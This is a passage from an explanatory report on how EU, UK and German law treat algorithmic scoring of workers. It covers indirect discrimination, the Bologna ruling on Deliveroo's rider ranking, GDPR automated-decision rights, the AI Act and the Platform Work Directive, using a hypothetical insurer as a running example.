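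Section 19 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* sets a similar test, in which the employer must show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The worker must also show that the practice put her personally at the disadvantage. The section covers sex, marriage and civil partnership, but marriage and civil partnership are protected only at work, according to the Legal Action Group's guide *Introduction and statutory machinery*. If a score rewarded willingness to relocate and married staff were less able to move, a married handler in Britain could challenge it. Title VII and general EU law have no such rule for marital status.

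Since January 2024, section 19A of the *Equality Act 2010* has also protected people outside the group who suffer the same disadvantage. In an earlier example, 80 of Marlow's women and 40 of its men took long leave and lost points for it. If the penalty indirectly discriminates against women, a man who lost points for substantially the same reason can challenge it too.

### Who has to prove what

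Under the directive, a worker must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. Section 136 of the Equality Act contains a similar rule.

A worker does not have to explain why a score disadvantages her group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, a gap with a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. Nobody knew why the gap existed. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates did not need to explain it, because the law requires proof that the practice causes the disadvantage, but not proof of why. The employer could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up.

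If Marlow were in Britain, a woman working there could rely on *Essop* to challenge the score as a whole without finding out which of its features lowered her result. In the United States, she would normally have to identify the particular practice responsible.

But she would still need to know that women score lower, and the employer holds that information. In *Meister* (2012), a company rejected a software developer twice without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held that the developer had no right to this information under the discrimination directives, but that a court could take into account the company's refusal to disclose anything. *Danfoss* and the Pay Transparency Directive give workers more protection on pay.

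### Deliveroo's rider ranking

On December 31, 2020, a court in Bologna applied these rules to a score that the food delivery company Deliveroo gave its riders. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes the court's order as unprecedented in Europe.

Riders booked their shifts through an app. Those with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m., when only the leftover shifts remained. The score had two parts:

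- Reliability fell if a rider booked a shift and neither cancelled it at least 24 hours ahead nor logged in within 15 minutes of its start.
- Participation counted how often a rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. between Friday and Sunday.

Three local unions sued, arguing that a rider who went on strike, fell ill or had to look after a child lost as many points as one who simply didn't bother to work. The court agreed about strikes. The rule was the same for every rider, but it put strikers at a particular disadvantage because they would lose points and then find fewer shifts to book. The court treated this as indirect discrimination on the ground of belief, which it read as including union activity.

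Deliveroo replied that a striking rider could log in and then refuse deliveries. The court rejected this because riders had to travel to the delivery zone to log in, which is hardly compatible with staying away from work. A witness also said that Deliveroo could step in to protect a rider's score after an accident or a fault in the app, so the company could take reasons into account when it wanted to.

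Deliveroo also had the burden of rebutting the unions' case, and it failed because it offered no evidence of how the algorithm worked, although it could have done so. The court awarded the unions €50,000, even though they had not named any injured rider, and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. Lomas reports in *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm* that Deliveroo said it no longer used the booking model.

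The Bologna order came from a first-instance court and did not concern sex, so it does not settle whether such scores discriminate against women. But the legal definition of indirect discrimination is nearly the same for sex as for belief. If women miss more shifts because a child is ill, a score that counts every absence equally disadvantages them for the reason the Bologna court gave. The rule on maternity leave is simpler, because Directive 2006/54 defines any less favourable treatment related to that leave as discrimination.

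An employer that wants to avoid Deliveroo's mistake has to know why people were absent, but data about illness and union activity is among the types that EU law protects most strictly. The best solution is probably for the HR department to remove protected absences from the count before the data reaches the model, so the model needs no information about the reasons.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

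The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to a score whether or not it disadvantages any group. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused promotion would probably qualify, but a bonus that is €200 smaller might not, unless the worker was legally entitled to the money.

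An employer may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the worker, a law authorises it or the worker explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely safely on consent, because few employees feel free to refuse. Necessity is also doubtful at a firm like Marlow, where managers could review 400 bonuses themselves. Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the worker can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

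The Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* (2023) makes it harder for employers to argue that Article 22 does not apply to them because a manager makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a bank refused her a loan. The agency said that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how the agency had produced it.

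The ruling concerned two separate companies, but the same problem can arise when a manager relies on a vendor's model without understanding it. The Court did not say how heavily the decision-maker must rely on the score. An employer could measure this reliance by recording how often managers depart from the score. If they changed only two of 400 bonuses, it would be difficult to argue that they were making the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly considered that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts.

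The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package of changes to digital law, so employers should check the current text before relying on its exceptions.

### The right to an explanation

When a decision falls under Article 22, the worker is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it.

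The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

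At Marlow, a handler could learn from such an explanation that she would have scored 0.55 points higher if she had not taken long leave. If she took maternity leave, that would be strong evidence of sex discrimination. For other kinds of leave, it would show only how the leave affected her own score. She would still need to find out whether the penalty falls more often on women, but the GDPR gives her access only to her own data.

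### Britain's looser rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes to automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows employers to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell workers about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter approach remains only for decisions that use specially protected data.

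UK law treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. This should include decisions where a manager approves every score without checking it. The *SCHUFA* ruling might have the same effect in the EU, but EU rulings made after 2020 don't bind UK courts.

The change matters most to an employer that wants to set bonuses by software alone. In the EU it would need to qualify for one of the three exceptions, while in the UK it could usually go ahead and deal with complaints afterwards. Being able to complain afterwards is much less useful to a worker who has no reason to suspect that her leave lowered her score than to one who knows her score is wrong.

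### When marital status reveals sexual orientation

Under the GDPR, an employer may use workers' gender and marital status to test a score for bias if it has an ordinary lawful reason and keeps the data secure. Neither is among the special categories of data, such as sexual orientation, that the GDPR protects most strictly.

Information about a spouse can count as special-category data. In case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests, and the authorities would have published the declaration online with his partner's name. The Court of Justice held that this involved special-category data, because a partner's name can indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation.

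A column that records only "married" or "single" normally doesn't reveal a worker's sexual orientation, but a spouse's name or gender does when combined with the worker's own gender. In Italy, the marital-status column alone can reveal it, because civil unions there are only for same-sex couples. An employer may need a spouse's name to run a health plan, but this does not entitle it to use the name in a scoring model. Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on special-category data, which includes sexual orientation, more tightly than other automated decisions. It generally requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

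### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of their work. A system can be high-risk even if a manager always makes the final decision, so the Act covers many scores that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but not if they profile people, which includes scoring their performance at work.

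Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must manage risks, document how the system works, examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer that builds its own model takes on these duties. At Marlow, examining the data should mean asking whether managers' ratings are fair to women, but the Act sets no maximum gap and does not require blind grading or any other particular test.

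An employer that buys a system has fewer duties than the provider. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. Workers significantly affected by a decision can ask what role the system played in it. Companies that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

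These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Pannini and Benassi report that the Act will require human oversight of algorithmic management from December 2027. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model on each year's ratings counts as a significant change, so an employer could try to keep an old model exempt for years.

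Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. So a call centre in the EU could not use AI to score its agents on how cheerful they sound. Britain has no equivalent ban because, as Pannini and Benassi point out, it has no AI-specific law.

### Scores that are not AI

The AI Act defines AI much as Illinois law does, so the Act does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. According to Stan, most of the tools in the OECD's survey of employers are of this kind.

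Purificato raised the same problem in 2021, when the Act was only a draft. Deliveroo may have used AI to predict how many riders it would need, but its riders' scores could have come from a simple rule that deducted points for each missed shift. If so, the score that the Bologna court found discriminatory would not have been produced by AI. Purificato recommended extending the Act to such rules.

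Marlow's weighted sum is a borderline case of an AI system under the Act. The software learned the weights from data, which suggests that it qualifies. But the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 place some uses of linear regression outside the definition, in a passage that is hard to interpret. It would be odd if Marlow could avoid the Act by choosing a simpler formula, since the formula reproduces the managers' bias as closely as a more complicated model would.

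National laws fill part of the gap. Stan points to Italy and Spain as having more targeted rules. Since 2021, companies in Spain have had to tell workers' representatives about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. A simple points system can count as such an algorithm.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 closes much of this gap for companies like Deliveroo. It applies to digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise work that customers request through an app or website. Its rules cover automated systems that make or support significant decisions about workers, whether or not the systems count as AI. Many of these rules also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

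Platforms must tell workers which factors an automated system uses and how important each one is. They must evaluate the system's effects, including those on equal treatment, at least every two years. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Under these rules, Deliveroo's riders would have known that missed shifts and weekend evenings determined their scores, and the company would have had to check whether this disadvantaged women.

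The directive also forbids platforms to process personal data to infer characteristics such as health, union membership or sexual orientation. Gender and marital status are not on that list, so a platform can still test whether the other features in its scoring model reveal them. None of these rules would apply to Marlow, because it is an insurer and not a platform.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. That deadline has only just passed, so some countries may not have met it. Workers in a country that is late generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts there must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

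The table compares how far each law reaches as of December 2026.

| Law | Does it cover a simple points system? | Does it cover a trained model? | Does it apply if a manager makes the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and British discrimination law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Only if the manager relies heavily on the score |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Only if the manager's involvement is not meaningful |
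| AI Act, high-risk rules (reported for December 2027) | No | Usually; simple regressions are uncertain | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive (through national law) | Yes, on platforms | Yes, on platforms | Yes, if the system supports a significant decision |

### Germany's reform

Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act, which protects workers against discrimination by gender but does not list marital status. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would give workers four months instead of two to claim compensation. It would also create a free conciliation service, which could ask an employer for documents and propose a non-binding settlement. The bill sets no penalty for an employer that refuses to provide the documents.

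The bill contains no rule on algorithms. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"), criticised this omission on November 11. Their example is a Black delivery driver who lost access to his work account because face-recognition software failed to identify him.

*Gleiche Rechte für alle* (2026), a motion by Germany's Green party, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, acknowledges that the ban on indirect discrimination in Germany's anti-discrimination act can already cover algorithms, even though the act does not mention them. The party wants the act to mention them explicitly. It also asks for independent audits, a right to know which data and factors decided a case, confirmation that statistics can be enough to shift the burden of proof, and an extension of the time limit for claims to 12 months.

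Granting the requests about information and proof would help workers more than an explicit mention of algorithms would. A German claims handler can already argue that a penalty for leave discriminates against women, but she has no way to learn that the penalty exists or whom it affects. Without that information, two extra months would be of little use to her.

The German parliament has missed the bill's planned starting date of June 19, 2026. Experts disagreed about the bill at a committee hearing on October 5, according to the parliamentary notice *Expertenstreit um die Novelle zum Antidiskriminierungsgesetz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). In *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, von Stosch (2026) argued at the end of October that the bill only partly achieves its aim of protecting people more effectively. The bill was apparently still before parliament in early December,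 so there may be time to add a rule on algorithms.
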